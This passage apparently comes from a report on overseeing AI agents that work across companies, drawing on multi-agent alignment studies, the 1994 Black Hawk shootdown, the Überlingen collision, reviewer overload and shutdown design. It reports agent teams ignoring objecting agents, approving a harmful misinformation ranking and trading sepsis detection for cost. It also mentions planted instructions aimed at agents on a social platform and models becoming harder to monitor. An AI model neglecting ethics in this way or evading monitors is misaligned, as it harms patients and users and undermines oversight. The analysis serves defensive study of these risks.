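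A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 15-day limit like the one in Article 73, OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. Services Australia had not detected it either.

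A named contact would have helped at the receiving end. NASA and SpaceX wrote notification duties into their agreement before they needed them, but OpenAI and Services Australia had no such agreement about OpenAI's agents. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce to examine why the intrusion went unnoticed and whether OpenAI committed a crime. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

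### How responsibility gets lost inside a team of agents

Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people in a group each leave a problem to the others. Two studies involving Anthropic researchers found something similar in teams of AI agents. Each team had one operator and a common goal, so separate ownership did not cause the behaviour.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, in scenarios based on American enforcement cases, and two asked for software. A grading model scored the proposals against the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale. Single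 agents refused some jobs, and their lead was 2.27 points with the refusals left out. In a separate check on 74 proposals, people who did not know whether a single agent or a team had written each one also rated the single agents' work as more ethical.

The transcripts suggest how the teams came to neglect ethics. A manager agent divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to drop concerns outside their assignment. Other agents ignored those that objected, then left them off later emails. In one software task, an agent proposed a ranking of news articles that would have maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

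With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same in the other. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, though one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other often couldn't format its emails correctly.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed this up with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model in a shared workspace. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, and the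 average cost could not be lower than

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents knew both goals, saving money and catching sepsis cases, and had to choose between them. Teams chose to save money far more often than single agents did, and their programs caught a smaller share of the cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A good result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of the result on the other, and newer models did not reliably solve the problem.

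Srinivasan and colleagues then checked whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The table compares several arrangements with an ordinary team, across all five models. The last column estimates how much of each improvement remains when comparing runs in which the agents did the same amount of testing, noticing and fixing.

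| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra cases after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which suggests that teams did worse mainly because nobody took charge of the whole program. However, a language model judged the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgement. The evidence is also weaker in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

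The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, which was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any coder's files. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a safety document that set out what a safe system had to do. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it seems to have helped by making them more cautious in their own parts.

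A lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models. In the sepsis task, teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both the lead and the document. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring them to refer concerns to the manager. These two measures resemble the ways of assigning responsibility that Thompson rejected, to the whole group and to the person at the top. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable.

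Companies that want a safety lead for a joint task would have to negotiate one. The supplier is unlikely to let the manufacturer's agent change its packing schedule, so a lead between companies would have less power than the one in the experiment. The three companies could still agree to make the purchasing agent responsible for the whole delivery and require the other two agents to answer its questions. The purchasing agent would then have had to compare the truck's arrival with the new ready time on Thursday, and it already had the authority to change the booking. Neither study tested a lead that can only ask other companies' agents to act.

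## What joint human operations teach, and where the comparison fails at machine speed

A safety lead that can only ask other companies' agents to act is in much the same position as an officer in a military coalition. Armies and allied countries have long worked together without merging their commands or sharing all their files, and they have investigated some of their failures in great detail.

Military writers distinguish unity of command, in which one commander has authority over everyone in an operation, from unity of effort, in which organisations work towards agreed aims even without a common commander. The three companies in the bearings delivery have no common commander, so they can achieve unity of effort at most.

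Forces also use shared written orders and a common operational picture, a single display of where everyone is and what they are doing. They post liaison officers to each other's headquarters and keep units apart in space or time. An American-led force over northern Iraq had most of these arrangements in 1994, but its fighters still shot down two of its own helicopters.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

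In 1991, a coalition of 13 countries began Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition banned Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel. American F-15 fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, while US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft, tracked both.

According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the head of the task force had operational control of the American units but only tactical control of the Turkish, French and British ones. Operational control is the authority to command units and assign them tasks, while tactical control covers only their movements during a mission. The task force's air commander had operational control of the AWACS and the fighters, and tactical control of the Army's helicopters. The air commander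 therefore had formal authority to direct the movements of every aircraft in the accident.

On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks with 26 people on board flew deep into the zone towards the city of Irbil. Their crews had told the AWACS crew where they were going. Two F-15s then arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft, and the lead pilot reported a slow, low-flying contact on radar. An AWACS controller replied that there was nothing there. When the pilot reported it again, the AWACS crew could see the contact too, but nobody said that it might be friendly.

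The pilots also queried the contact electronically. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey report that the lead pilot's screen showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none. The helicopters were sending the wrong code for the zone, and the head of the accident board partly blamed this for the missing replies. GAO found that some of the queries should have worked regardless of the code, and nobody has established why they failed.

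The lead pilot then flew past once and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks on short wings, for Iraqi Hind helicopters. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took the answer as confirmation. The purchasing agent's "Noted" was ambiguous in the same way. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, each F-15 fired one missile, and everyone on board the helicopters died.

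Much of the information that could have prevented the shootdown existed somewhere in the task force:

| Information | Who had it | Who needed it | Why it did not get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helicopters' route and times | The Army's coordination centre | F-15 pilots | The daily flight order listed the helicopters only "as required" |
| The helicopters were heading for Irbil | The AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | The AWACS controller for the zone, and the F-15 pilots | The first controller did not look up the code name for Irbil and never handed the flight over |
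| Helicopters could enter before the fighters had searched the zone | The helicopter crews | F-15 pilots and the AWACS crew | Nobody told them about this exception to the rules |
| The helicopters lacked the F-15s' anti-jamming radios | The task force's commander | F-15 pilots | The Black Hawk was missing from the list of aircraft that needed ordinary radio |
| The wingman had not identified the helicopters | The wingman | The lead pilot | "Tally two" sounded like a confirmation |

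The task force's commander believed that the fighter pilots knew the helicopters' schedule, because he had seen it in the briefings of the F-16 squadron he flew with. According to Leveson and colleagues, that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedule because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron had not done the same.

The joint command failed to prevent the accident partly because people did not treat the helicopters as part of the command. The president of the accident board, whose opinion GAO reprints, found that the AWACS controllers shared the view that helicopter flights were not an integral part of the air operation. Leveson and colleagues note that the Army's and the Air Force's lines of command met only near the top. The task force had abolished the post responsible for communication between them without replacing it. No one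 from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

Another officer aboard the AWACS, the airborne command element, was there to supervise combat. The accident board cited testimony that he had no power to make decisions, but GAO found that he could have stopped the attack and that the pilots should have reported to him before they fired. He heard the lead pilot identify the helicopters as Hinds, but later testified that he had no idea the pilots would react so quickly. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had ignored an airborne command element's orders to break off an intercept, and the director of air operations had told their squadron's representative that the airborne command element's word was final.

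In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident through "practical drift", the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. For example, helicopters usually stayed near the border of the zone, so the AWACS controller who had them on the way in kept them, because that was less work than handing them over. This was safe until the day two helicopters flew much further. The task force had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so nobody had much reason to question such habits.

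Leveson and colleagues disagree with Snook about why the handover did not happen that day. Snook blames a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. But controllers usually kept control of the helicopters even when they sat together, so a working terminal might not have helped.

The commanders began making changes the next day. They put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and required a spoken check of the electronic identification before any aircraft entered the zone. None of these steps required a new command structure.

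### What each arrangement assumes about people

| Arrangement | What it supplies | What it assumes about people | Whether AI agents meet the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single commander | Someone who can settle conflicts | They obey and report anything unusual | Partly inside one company; agents from different companies have no common commander |
| Agreed aims | Direction without constant orders | They work out for themselves what their partners need | Rarely, unless their instructions require it |
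| Shared orders | One written plan | They read it and understand it the same way | They can read all of it, but may interpret a word such as "deadline" differently |
| A common operational picture | The current state of the task | They know what it leaves out and agree on what it means | Not reliably |
| Liaison officers | Knowledge of both organisations | They ask questions that nobody assigned, and both sides trust them | Largely untested, and private files limit what an agent can know |
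| Separation in space or time | Fewer conflicts to settle | They keep to the limits and announce exceptions | Yes, if software enforces the limits |

Companies can borrow the idea of tactical control even though they have no common commander. The allied governments let the task force direct their units' movements but kept the authority to command those units. The bearings delivery already works a little like this, since the purchasing agent may change the collection time while the carrier chooses the truck and driver. A company that won't let a partner run its agent may still grant this limited power, especially if the contract lists what the power covers.

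Agreed aims depend much more on what people bring to the task. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, the US Army officer Richard Farnell credits the coalition's rapid success against Iraq in 1991 to a shared understanding that came from common doctrine and experience and let units act without constant coordination. All three companies in the bearings delivery wanted the goods to arrive by Friday, but this common aim did not lead the sales agent to ask about the truck.

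Farnell's main argument is that a common operational picture gives teams the same data but does not guarantee a shared understanding, because teams with different assumptions, authority and incentives can draw incompatible conclusions from one display. Faster analysis can then make them act on their disagreement sooner. In his invented example, an adversary closes the waters around a group of islands for three days, and American commanders ask an AI system for options before they have agreed on their political aims. The options may then reflect the assumptions of one branch of the armed forces. Farnell argues from experience and offers no measurements.

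Experiments with AI agents partly support it. The teams that shared a dashboard of computing jobs without communicating still wasted most of their budget. But agents can also fail because they interpret the same data identically. All nine agents in the server test understood the situation the same way, but this did not settle who should do what, and they all crowded onto the recovered server.

A shared picture can also mislead people. When the Black Hawks flew behind mountains, their radar signals faded, and the AWACS crew removed the helicopter symbol from the screens. The senior director explained at his court martial that commanders on the ground saw the same display, and that a symbol in the wrong place would have made it inaccurate. But a blank space was worse than a misplaced symbol. A marker such as "two friendly helicopters, last seen at 10:12, heading for Irbil, position unknown"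 would have been accurate and might have saved the people aboard.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains such a picture for a group of ships. The agent decides which sensors to consult, so it also decides which gaps matter. When the watch changes, it passes on its inferences together with its observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The scenario is untested, but the AI Village agents' empty contact file shows how an entry without a known basis can mislead everyone who reads it.

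A liaison officer can ask what an unfamiliar entry means or notice an omission, such as helicopters that nobody has mentioned. An AI agent could do part of this job for two companies if both gave it access to their schedules. However, it would also need access to facts that neither company had thought to ask for, and companies with secrets have good reasons to refuse that access.

Separation is probably the easiest arrangement to transfer to software. Fighters had to search the zone before anyone else entered, a rule meant to separate aircraft by time. It failed because the fighter pilots did not know about the exception for helicopters. A booking system can store exceptions with the rule and refuse any entry that neither the rule nor an exception allows. The drone services' shared index already does something close to this.

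### The Überlingen collision

The Black Hawk crews and the fighter pilots had too little contact with each other. In a collision over southern Germany eight years later, the equipment on the two aircraft coordinated correctly, but an air traffic controller who could not see its instructions told one crew to do the opposite.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo aircraft collided after approaching each other at right angles at the same height. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's aircraft accident investigation agency, the BFU, puts the number of deaths at 71. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision warning system. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

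The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft went down. This timeline combines times from the BFU and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
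|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of nearby traffic |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The controller could learn of the TCAS instructions only from a crew's radio report, because the display did not show them. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after receiving it. That left the controller 13 seconds to understand the report, realise that the two instructions conflicted, and reverse an order that the Tupolev's crew was already carrying out.

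The crews also lacked a clear rule about which instruction took priority. The BFU's report, which FlightGlobal quotes, says that the only response TCAS allows to its instructions is to follow them. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the required procedures differently. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American rules told pilots to obey TCAS over a controller, while international rules did not address the conflict. Albright also describes a warning 17 months before Überlingen, when two aircraft nearly collided in Japan in January 2001 after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS in almost the same way.

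Agents from different companies could face the same kind of conflict. Suppose the supplier's and the carrier's agents agree to move a collection from 15:00 to 18:00, and a dispatcher who hasn't seen the change tells the driver to leave at 15:30. The dispatcher's order is correct under the old schedule but conflicts with a sound agreement. The companies need to settle in advance whose instruction takes priority. They should also show the dispatcher what the agents have agreed, because even a clear rule works badly if the dispatcher can't see when it applies.

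TCAS shows that machines on aircraft from different countries can coordinate in seconds without sharing their files. But it handles one narrow problem with a few instructions whose meanings everyone agreed on beforehand, whereas AI agents often have to work out during the task what they are coordinating about.

### A coalition in which every country brings its own agent

Armed forces are starting to buy AI agents for command work. Richard and colleagues report that the US Department of War launched a project called Agent Network in June 2026 to search intelligence systems and present options to commanders. They use an invented coalition to explain what could happen when several countries buy such agents.

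In their scenario, each country's AI system follows its own rules on the use of force, secrecy and authority. It sends summaries in ordinary language to a coalition-level agent, which combines them into advice. Each country then carries out decisions through its own chain of command. Connecting a new country's system changes who exchanges information with whom, possibly without any government's approval, though it may look like a purely technical change. It also makes the earlier account of who was responsible for what out of date.

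Testing each country's system separately may not reveal how the coalition will behave. Engineers choose a system's inputs in a test, but in use those inputs include whatever the other agents write, and the connections between agents can change during the task. Richard and colleagues call this a problem of composition, because the behaviour of the parts no longer reliably predicts the behaviour of the whole.

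In one example, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound by itself, but together they make conflicting assumptions about where the same forces will be and when. Staff officers might have found the contradiction while talking to each other, but those conversations no longer happen if a coordinating agent combines the plans. An error can also become more convincing as agents pass it on, because each recipient sees a conclusion that another agent has apparently accepted.

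These claims are mostly inferences. Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on military testing, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but did not run any agents. They do cite measurements from outside the military. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Another study found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A coalition that tested such a design only once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

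### How the comparison with people breaks down

The most obvious difference is the time available for clarification. The Black Hawk encounter lasted eight minutes, and the officer who could have stopped it didn't act in time. Agents that exchange several messages a second could finish a bad deal before anyone has read the first message. But companies can decide how fast their agents make commitments. The airspace rules over Iraq were written to slow an engagement so that commanders could check, but they depended on the pilots' discipline. Software can enforce a delay more dependably, as the blocked checkout did in the group orders. Many business tasks are also slow. The bearings delivery took a day and a half, so speed had little to do with its failure.

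People who train together learn many things that their orders don't include. The AWACS crew had not trained together enough. It was their first day as a team, and they had done one incomplete simulator session instead of the required two. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes a 1993 statement by the Air Force Secretary that briefings before each mission were sufficient and that such operations needed no special training. An AI agent's instructions are essentially a briefing of this kind. Its model may contain a lot of general information about freight, but the agent won't have the information that a particular warehouse often runs late unless someone writes that down or the agent keeps a memory of earlier deliveries.

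Such a memory could bring back practical drift. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, even when nobody updates the software, so a test in January may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in June. An agent that learns a partner is usually punctual could stop checking, much as the AWACS controllers stopped handing over helicopters.

Unlike AI agents, people can also lose their careers or their freedom. After the shootdown, the Air Force investigated 14 officers. It tried one, who was acquitted, and later barred both pilots from flying for three years. The prospect of punishment had not made anyone on the AWACS speak up, so its value as a safeguard is easy to overstate. That prospect also made the investigation harder. The pilots' explanations right after the event differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible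 charges. An AI agent's owner may also have money at stake, and can withhold or edit the agent's log.

Another difference is that many agents may be copies of one model. People use a second opinion because they expect different people to make different mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, all three miss an error with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the three are identical copies with the same information, they may all miss the same 10%, and the extra checks achieve nothing. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend buying from different suppliers. Companies that deal with each other may not know that their agents run on the same model. Human checks are not fully independent either. The wingman let the attack continue although he had not identified the helicopters. Snook calls the belief that extra people automatically add safety "the fallacy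 of social redundancy".

Finally, agents can make far more handoffs than people can follow. According to GAO, an official who had worked on the case counted over 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown, and the accident board needed testimony from 137 witnesses to reconstruct the events of one morning. Fifty agents that each make one handoff a minute produce 3,000 an hour. An attentive colleague on the AWACS might have noticed a missed handover, but a person monitoring these agents would have to find it among thousands of handoffs.

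### What agents can do better

The lead F-15 pilot forgot to switch on his recording tape and did not ask his wingman to switch on his own, so investigators had to rely on the pilots' testimony for parts of the encounter. An agent's software can automatically record every message and action before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

Investigators can also replay an agent's run, which they can't do with a pilot's actions. According to Richard and colleagues, investigators can store every reply the agent received from its model and tools, then feed the same replies back to it. By changing one reply, they could test whether the purchasing agent would have moved the truck if it had seen the 15:00 arrival time. The replay covers only what the software recorded and can't show how the other companies' agents would have reacted to the change.

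Agents don't get tired of checking, either. Two experienced instructors were on the AWACS to help the new crew, but during the encounter one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep. An agent could compare the truck's arrival with the ready time every minute for a week without losing concentration. But Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents may not check each other's claims at the source unless a procedure requires it.

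Software can also keep a question open until someone answers it. After the Black Hawks disappeared from radar, an AWACS surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about them. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. A system for AI agents could instead keep the question attached to the task and block any step that depends on the answer.

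## How people can approve, watch and stop a task they only partly control

Blocking a step until a person answers a question works only if someone has time to answer, and agents can ask questions much faster than people can answer them. When a task has two principals, each can approve, watch and stop only the work on its own side.

### How a reviewer falls behind

Suppose the pump manufacturer were busier, and its agents sent 40 consequential actions an hour to one reviewer. A careful review takes three minutes, so the reviewer clears 20 an hour and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After two hours, 40 actions are waiting, and the newest will wait another two hours. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 160 actions, which would take another full shift to review.

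A second reviewer would raise the capacity to exactly 40 an hour. That still isn't enough if the actions arrive unevenly, because reviewers can't recover the time they lose in a quiet spell. For one reviewer, random arrivals and three-minute reviews, the average wait before a review starts is

3ρ ÷ (2(1 − ρ)) minutes

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 10 actions an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the wait is 1.5 minutes. With 16 it is 6 minutes, and with 19 it is 28.5.

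An overloaded reviewer may work faster. At 90 seconds per review, one person can approve 40 actions an hour, and the log will show no backlog. Reid and colleagues describe how people facing a stream of requests start to trust the software too much, then approve by reflex, and eventually lose the skills to spot a mistake. This can go on for a long time before a bad action gets through. Richard and colleagues make the same point about military systems, where an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system.

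A company can measure the problem by planting known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten in a quiet hour but five in a busy one, the busy hour brings more requests than the reviewer can check reliably. The company can then slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. But it can't slow down a supplier's agent, which may keep sending offers that expire within minutes. Its contract with the supplier would have to cap requests per hour or set reply times that a person can meet.

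### When the second approval comes too late

When an action needs two approvals, the first can go out of date before the second arrives. Suppose that on Thursday morning the agents agree to move the bearings collection to 17:30, using the carrier's last free truck, and that both the manufacturer and the supplier require a person to approve the change. The manufacturer's reviewer checks that the truck is free and approves at 11:15. At 12:40 the carrier gives the truck to another customer. The supplier's reviewer, who has a two-hour backlog, approves at 13:15, so the log contains both approvals for a collection that no longer has a truck.

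The chance that an approval is out of date depends on its age and on how quickly the facts change. If relevant changes come at random, once every H hours on average, the chance that nothing has changed after w hours is e^(−w/H). With a change every four hours on average, an approval is out of date 39% of the time after two hours and 4% of the time after ten minutes.

The companies can therefore keep the first approval more recent by asking the supplier first. If the manufacturer's reviewer then needs only ten minutes, the first approval is ten minutes old when the second is given, instead of two hours, and the whole process takes no longer. To arrange this, each company has to tell the other how long its queue is.

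Approvals that expire are safer but can create a deadlock. If one company's approval lapses after an hour and the other company's queue takes two hours, the companies will never hold two valid approvals at once. The carrier could reserve the truck until both people have answered, but it might turn away other customers for a booking that is never approved. A less wasteful solution is for software to recheck the truck, the price and the ready time when the last approval arrives, and to ask the reviewers again only if something has changed.

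Two approvals may also provide less assurance than they seem to. The manufacturer's reviewer can't open the supplier's packing records, and the supplier's reviewer can't open the truck booking. Each may assume the other has checked the record they can't open, so the approval form should state what each reviewer looked at.

### Deciding which actions need a person

Most actions don't need a reviewer. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and have people review actions that are irreversible, unusual, high-impact or external, or in which the agent has low confidence. If three-quarters of the manufacturer's 40 actions an hour are routine, people review the other 10, and the average wait falls to a minute and a half.

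A rule that a person must approve "external" actions is hard to apply to a purchasing agent, because almost everything it does affects another company. Companies need finer thresholds, and a limit on the value of each order is not enough. If a person reviews only orders above $5,000, an agent can place ten orders of $4,900 in one day and commit $49,000 without review. This can happen without any attempt to avoid the rule. A second limit on the daily total prevents it.

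The two companies may also disagree about what counts as a large risk. A $400 truck booking means little to the manufacturer but may be most of a day's profit for a small carrier. The safest arrangement is to review any action that exceeds either company's threshold, although this lets the more cautious company slow down the other.

An agent can apply a threshold only to the facts it has. The purchasing agent in the bearings delivery had instructions to alert a buyer to dangerous changes, but the instructions didn't help on Thursday because the agent hadn't looked up the truck's arrival time. Under a better rule, the agent would send a change to a person whenever it couldn't confirm a fact that the outcome depends on. People would have more changes to review, at least until the agents learned to ask each other first.

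People can agree on limits in advance instead of approving each change. The three companies could allow their agents to move a collection by up to four hours within the same day, at an extra cost of up to $200, as long as the goods would be ready before the truck arrived. Only changes outside those limits would go to a person. As with spending limits, the agents must check the current version of these limits before they act.

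Waiting periods, such as a cooling-off period for large purchases, give people time to object. Reid and colleagues also recommend them to slow down agents that react to each other in a market. But a waiting period doesn't increase the number of actions a reviewer can examine. If agents propose 40 actions an hour and the reviewer can examine only 20, a one-hour wait lets the reviewer choose the riskiest 20, but the other 20 still go unexamined.

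The companies also have to agree on whether silence means consent or refusal. If the supplier assumes consent and the manufacturer assumes refusal, the supplier may ship goods that the manufacturer believes it never ordered.

### What neither owner can see

A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss what they are doing together with everyone else's. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. In one of their examples, many consumers use agents to find the cheapest supplier of a service such as electricity or insurance. A seller cuts its price slightly and all the agents switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next seller, which then does the same. If 1,000 households have such agents, each household's log shows a few sensible switches, and the instability is visible only when somebody combines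 all 1,000 logs.

Attacks can be hard to spot when each owner sees only what its own agent reads. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. They included 60 copies of the same post from one source. A company whose agent read one copy would see a single odd request, while the platform could see all 60.

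Each owner's view of its own agent is also getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what it does.

Reid and colleagues propose that participants report incidents to each other and send data to a shared monitoring system. It would look for joint patterns, such as prices that rise together or a sudden rush towards one supplier, and could slow or suspend the agents involved. For the three companies in the bearings delivery, even a simple shared alert could help, such as one that goes off whenever somebody changes a ready time and nobody changes or confirms the truck within half an hour.

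Shared monitoring requires companies to give up some confidentiality. A system that checks whether sellers are raising prices together needs their prices, and if the sellers can read its data, they can easily use it to coordinate. Sharing only totals protects them less when few companies take part. If two companies report a joint total of 900 orders and one of them placed 400, that company can work out that the other placed 500. With three companies, it learns only the sum of the other two, and with 50 it learns very little about any one of them. A small group therefore needs a neutral party that sees the data and sends back only alerts.

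In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, according to Reid and colleagues. Fraud is probably one of the easier problems to catch this way, because all the banks want to stop it and already know roughly what it looks like. Agents, by contrast, may fail together in ways that nobody thought to measure.

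For shared resources, Reid and colleagues want to keep the exact conditions that trigger an alarm secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But a company whose agent has been suspended will want to know why, and it can't contest a rule it isn't allowed to read. The companies could let an independent auditor check disputed alarms.

### Why switching off one agent may not stop the task

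Inside one company, an agent that shuts down can signal every agent it has launched to shut down too. Reid and colleagues call this recursive shutdown, and they suggest giving agents a limited lifespan in case the signal fails. A signal sent to another company's agent is only a request, which that company can decline.

Suppose the manufacturer suspects a fault and, at 10:00 on Thursday, switches off its purchasing agent, the only agent that could change the truck booking. The rest of the task continues, so the supplier keeps packing and the carrier still sends its truck. At 11:05 the supplier's message about the delay arrives and nobody reads it. The truck waits, leaves empty at 15:30, and the production line stops the next morning.

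Companies should distinguish between pausing an agent and switching it off completely. A paused agent makes no new commitments but still answers questions and cancels bookings. If the company thinks someone has hijacked the agent, a person has to take over these jobs. That person needs an up-to-date list of the agent's commitments, stored where the agent can't alter it.

Each agent also needs a safe default, the state it returns to when a partner stops responding. These defaults have to be compatible. The supplier might hold all goods until the buyer confirms, while the carrier keeps every booking until somebody cancels it. Both rules are reasonable, but if the buyer stops responding, the carrier will send a truck to a warehouse that won't release the goods.

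Doing nothing can also cause harm. Holding back a payment for a day usually does little damage, but holding back bearings can stop a factory and holding back medicine can kill someone. So the companies have to decide for each step whether the agents should continue, wait or undo what they have done.

### Undoing what has already happened

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem studied half-finished work in 1987. Some database jobs run for hours, and locking all the data until the end would keep everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting a long job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Every transaction that might need undoing gets a compensating transaction, C. They called the whole arrangement a saga. A saga either finishes,

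T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or it stops after some step j and the system works backwards:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses what a step was meant to do, but does not necessarily restore the earlier state. If a step reserved an airline seat, the compensating transaction cancels that reservation. It can't reset the number of free seats to its old value, because other people may have booked in the meantime. It also can't bring back a passenger who found the flight full and went elsewhere.

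The bearings delivery could work in the same way:

| Step | Compensating action | Who can do it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reserves 400 bearings | Release them | Supplier | Perhaps a lost sale to another buyer |
| Manufacturer books a truck | Cancel it | Manufacturer | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Supplier packs the goods | Return them to stock | Supplier | The cost of the work |
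| Truck leaves with the goods | Bring them back | Carrier | Up to 20 hours of driving |
| Manufacturer pays | Refund the money | Supplier | A delay, or a dispute if the supplier refuses |

Garcia-Molina and Salem could assume that one system would run all the compensating steps. Here, three companies have to run them, and some may not want to. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its principal can't reverse it alone. The other side may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. The principal then has to rely on goodwill, the contract's dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed.

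Some actions can't be undone or offset later. If the purchasing agent reveals the most its company would pay, the company can't make the supplier forget the figure. A company that receives customer data by mistake may promise to delete it, but the sender usually can't verify the deletion.

One precaution is to leave irreversible steps until after all the approvals. The companies may disagree about which step should come last, because the manufacturer would prefer to pay after the goods arrive and the supplier would prefer to ship after it has been paid. An escrow service can hold the money until the goods arrive, which gives both sides longer to back out.

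### Who may stop everyone

Each company can stop its own agent. A joint halt, in which all the agents stop taking new steps, requires an agreement between the companies because no one has authority over all of them.

The most cautious rule lets any participant halt everyone. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose 20 companies share a network and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false halt that day is

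1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If a halt needs alarms from two companies, the chance falls to about 1.7%. But that rule fails when only one company can see the danger, which will often happen when files are private. For example, only the supplier would notice that its sales agent had started promising goods it didn't have.

As a compromise, any one company could order a short pause, but only a second company or a named neutral person could extend it. The pause should also suspend the deadlines on open offers. Otherwise, a supplier that regrets its price could order a pause and wait for its offer to expire.

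Whoever calls a stop should have to record a reason. A company will probably hesitate too long if it must pay for everyone's lost time after raising an alarm in good faith. The agreement could therefore share the cost of the first few false alarms and restrict companies that keep raising false alarms. Milder measures can also reduce the damage from a mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing agents down first and pausing the whole system only if that doesn't work.

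### What uncoordinated halts did in the Flash Crash

Financial markets have tested both separate and joint halts on automated traders with different owners. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

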